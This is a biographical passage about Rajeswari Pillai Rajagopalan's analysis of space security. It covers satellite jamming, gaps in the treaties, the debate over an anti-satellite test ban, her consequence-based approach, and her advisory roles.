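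She thought such attacks could weaken the norm against interfering with other countries' satellites, because they are cheap and easy to deny. When an operator switches off a jammer, the signal returns, and the victim may not be able to tell an attack from a fault. Other governments then have little to condemn and some reason to try it themselves. She added that newer space powers seemed less attached to the old norms. She was surprisingly unworried about missiles, writing that states seldom breached the norm against anti-satellite tests, although India had done so two months earlier.

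She found gaps in all the existing rules:

- The Outer Space Treaty, which does little about conventional weapons, requires states to consult before any activity that might cause harmful interference, but no state had ever used this procedure.
- The UN Charter permits self-defence against an armed attack. It is unclear whether hacking or jamming a satellite counts as one, especially if a private company owns it.
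- The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that allocates radio frequencies, has rules against harmful interference. They do not distinguish deliberate from accidental interference, and they exempt military radio installations.
- Export controls have become less effective as more countries sell space technology, most of which also has civilian uses.

Rajagopalan wanted states to first agree on what counts as an armed attack in space, judged by its scale and effects. She suggested a neutral agency with a UN mandate to rule on complaints. She also proposed making governments responsible for attacks launched from their territory, modelled on the Security Council's Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. The UN Disarmament Commission could discuss the details and pass its conclusions to the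 General Assembly and the Security Council.

These are sensible places to start, but they depend on the states she was worried about. China, Russia and the United States all appear in her account of electronic weapons, and each has a veto in the Security Council. A neutral agency would also need evidence, and proving that someone had attacked its military satellites might require a government to reveal how they work.

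China and Russia also funded the project. Their funding had no obvious effect on the paper, in which Rajagopalan named both countries as suspects in attacks and did not endorse the treaty they favour. Porras was one of four people who commented on her drafts.

She developed the point about escalation at a UN webinar in May 2021. In her notes, *Geopolitical Risks and Implications for International Peace and Security* (Rajagopalan, 2021), she warned that during a crisis a government might mistake faulty equipment for an attack. Debris from a missile strike could also damage other countries' satellites and draw those countries into the conflict. She credited deterrence with keeping states from using anti-satellite missiles against each other, but argued that it also encourages secrecy, which makes rivals more suspicious, and that it may not prevent lesser forms of interference.

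### Treaties, test bans and consequences

Rajagopalan's views on space weapons have changed roughly as events have. In a 2011 research article, she saw signs that China's 2007 anti-satellite test was changing Indian policy, but thought it unclear whether India would build such a weapon. She distinguished militarisation, the use of satellites for military purposes, from weaponisation, which includes ground-based systems for destroying satellites. By that definition, India's own test in 2019 was a step towards weaponisation, which the Indian government says it opposes.

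After the 2019 test, she still thought India should work for a treaty, but she considered agreement among the major powers unrealistic. When Russia carried out an anti-satellite test the following year, Rajagopalan (2020) suggested that norms of responsible behaviour might be a better path than a legal measure. Rajagopalan (2022), in *India's Space Priorities Are Shifting Toward National Security*, explained why India might accept this. India's traditional partners among the non-aligned states insisted on binding, verifiable rules, but fear of China was pushing India towards the Quad, whose members were discussing norms. She admitted that the 2019 test had also harmed India's interest in keeping space peaceful.

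In the same article she urged India to join the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles for exploring the Moon. India joined in June 2023. The head of its space agency called the decision a political engagement with the United States. There is no evidence that her advice influenced the decision.

India did not change its position on anti-satellite tests. In November 2021 another Russian test produced more than 1,500 pieces of debris. The following April the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests with missiles launched from the Earth, and Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan were among the countries that followed, according to CAPS (2023), an Indian air power institute. India abstained in December 2022 when the General Assembly adopted a resolution calling on all states to make the same commitment.

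That month Rajagopalan published *Why an ASAT Test Ban Is Important*, which ORF reprinted on 20 December. The Diplomat's *asat test* archive lists it with the warning that continued peace in space, and access to it, are "not a given" if weaponisation continues. Governments can see a satellite break up, so they could ban tests without first agreeing on what a space weapon is. But a ban would leave existing missiles in place and would not address jamming.

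Her own institute, ORF, also published the opposite view. *An A-SAT test ban can wait* recommended that India test an anti-satellite missile from a ship and develop another for launch from aircraft. The article noted that a future Republican president could easily abandon the American commitment, which is a reasonable objection to any voluntary pledge.

India's official objection is different. In April 2019 diplomats at India's Permanent Mission to the UN expressed disappointment that the expert group had failed, and repeated that India wanted the Conference on Disarmament to negotiate a binding agreement. They said voluntary measures could complement a treaty but "cannot be a substitute" for one. Aya Iwamoto, a former Japanese diplomat, reported in the Japanese journal *Contemporary India Forum* (Iwamoto, Rajagopalan and Narayan, 2023) that India had abstained partly because it wanted a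 comprehensive approach instead of a measure against one kind of test. In a separate article in the same journal, Rajagopalan argued that dealing with threats one at a time was more realistic because the major powers were so divided.

Iwamoto suspected that India also wanted to keep its options open and choose its own timing. India declared a voluntary moratorium on further nuclear tests after those it held in 1998, so it can't object to such pledges in principle.

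There is still a good case for a treaty. A binding agreement is harder for a new government to drop, and it can apply the same obligations and inspections to everyone. Rajagopalan's own 2021 notes support this case. She pointed out that states had refrained from anti-satellite tests for two decades without any rule against them, and that breaking this norm had caused serious difficulties. A treaty might not have stopped China's 2007 test, but it would have made the test illegal. She replies that no such treaty is available, and the record of the UN talks so far supports her. In *Redressing Orbital Dangers*, Satyanath (2023) recommended a compromise in which India would pursue a binding ban on destructive tests alone. This would meet India's demand for a legally binding agreement, but not for a comprehensive one.

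In *A Consequence-based Approach Is Needed for Space Security* (The Diplomat, October 2023), Rajagopalan welcomed rules about behaviour as an improvement on rules about technology, since almost any satellite can do harm, but thought they did not help enough with complaints about interference. She proposed prohibiting acts according to their likely consequences, whatever tools the attacker used, an idea she had raised briefly in her UNIDIR paper. If a satellite lost data or contact with the ground, the loss would help to establish that an attack had taken place and how strong a response it justified.

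The approach would treat a hacker and a jammer alike if they did the same damage, and it would not go out of date with each new technology. But it does not help a government prove who was responsible, which she had identified as a central difficulty. Consequences also depend on circumstances. Ten minutes of jamming might be a nuisance to a television company, but during a crisis it could convince a nuclear power that someone was blinding its warning satellites. A rule based on likely consequences would have to forbid the second case in advance, and states would need to agree on which satellites and situations were that sensitive. A rule that applied only after actual damage would come too late.

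### Indian science policy and other advisory roles

Rajagopalan's main known advisory role for the Indian government after she left the NSCS was in 2020, when she co-chaired a group on strategic technologies for a new national Science, Technology and Innovation Policy (STIP). The government's principal scientific adviser and its Department of Science and Technology oversaw the work, according to her biography in the same Japanese journal. Hers was one of several thematic groups, and the government issued a draft policy for public comment at the end of the year. The biography does not describe her contribution, so particular proposals in the draft cannot be attributed to her.

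She was also vice-chair for civil society in the Global Expert Group on Sustainable Lunar Activities, according to the Moon Village Association's *Rajeswari Pillai Rajagoplan*, which misspells her surname. The association, a non-governmental organisation, created the group so that governments, companies and researchers could draft voluntary guidance for missions to the Moon. The post suited her because she wanted India to help shape lunar rules, but her part in the guidance is not documented.

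She is also a member of the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a group of former officials and specialists who work on nuclear and other security risks in the region. The network has publicised many of her articles, including *A Consequence-based Approach Is Needed for Space Security*.
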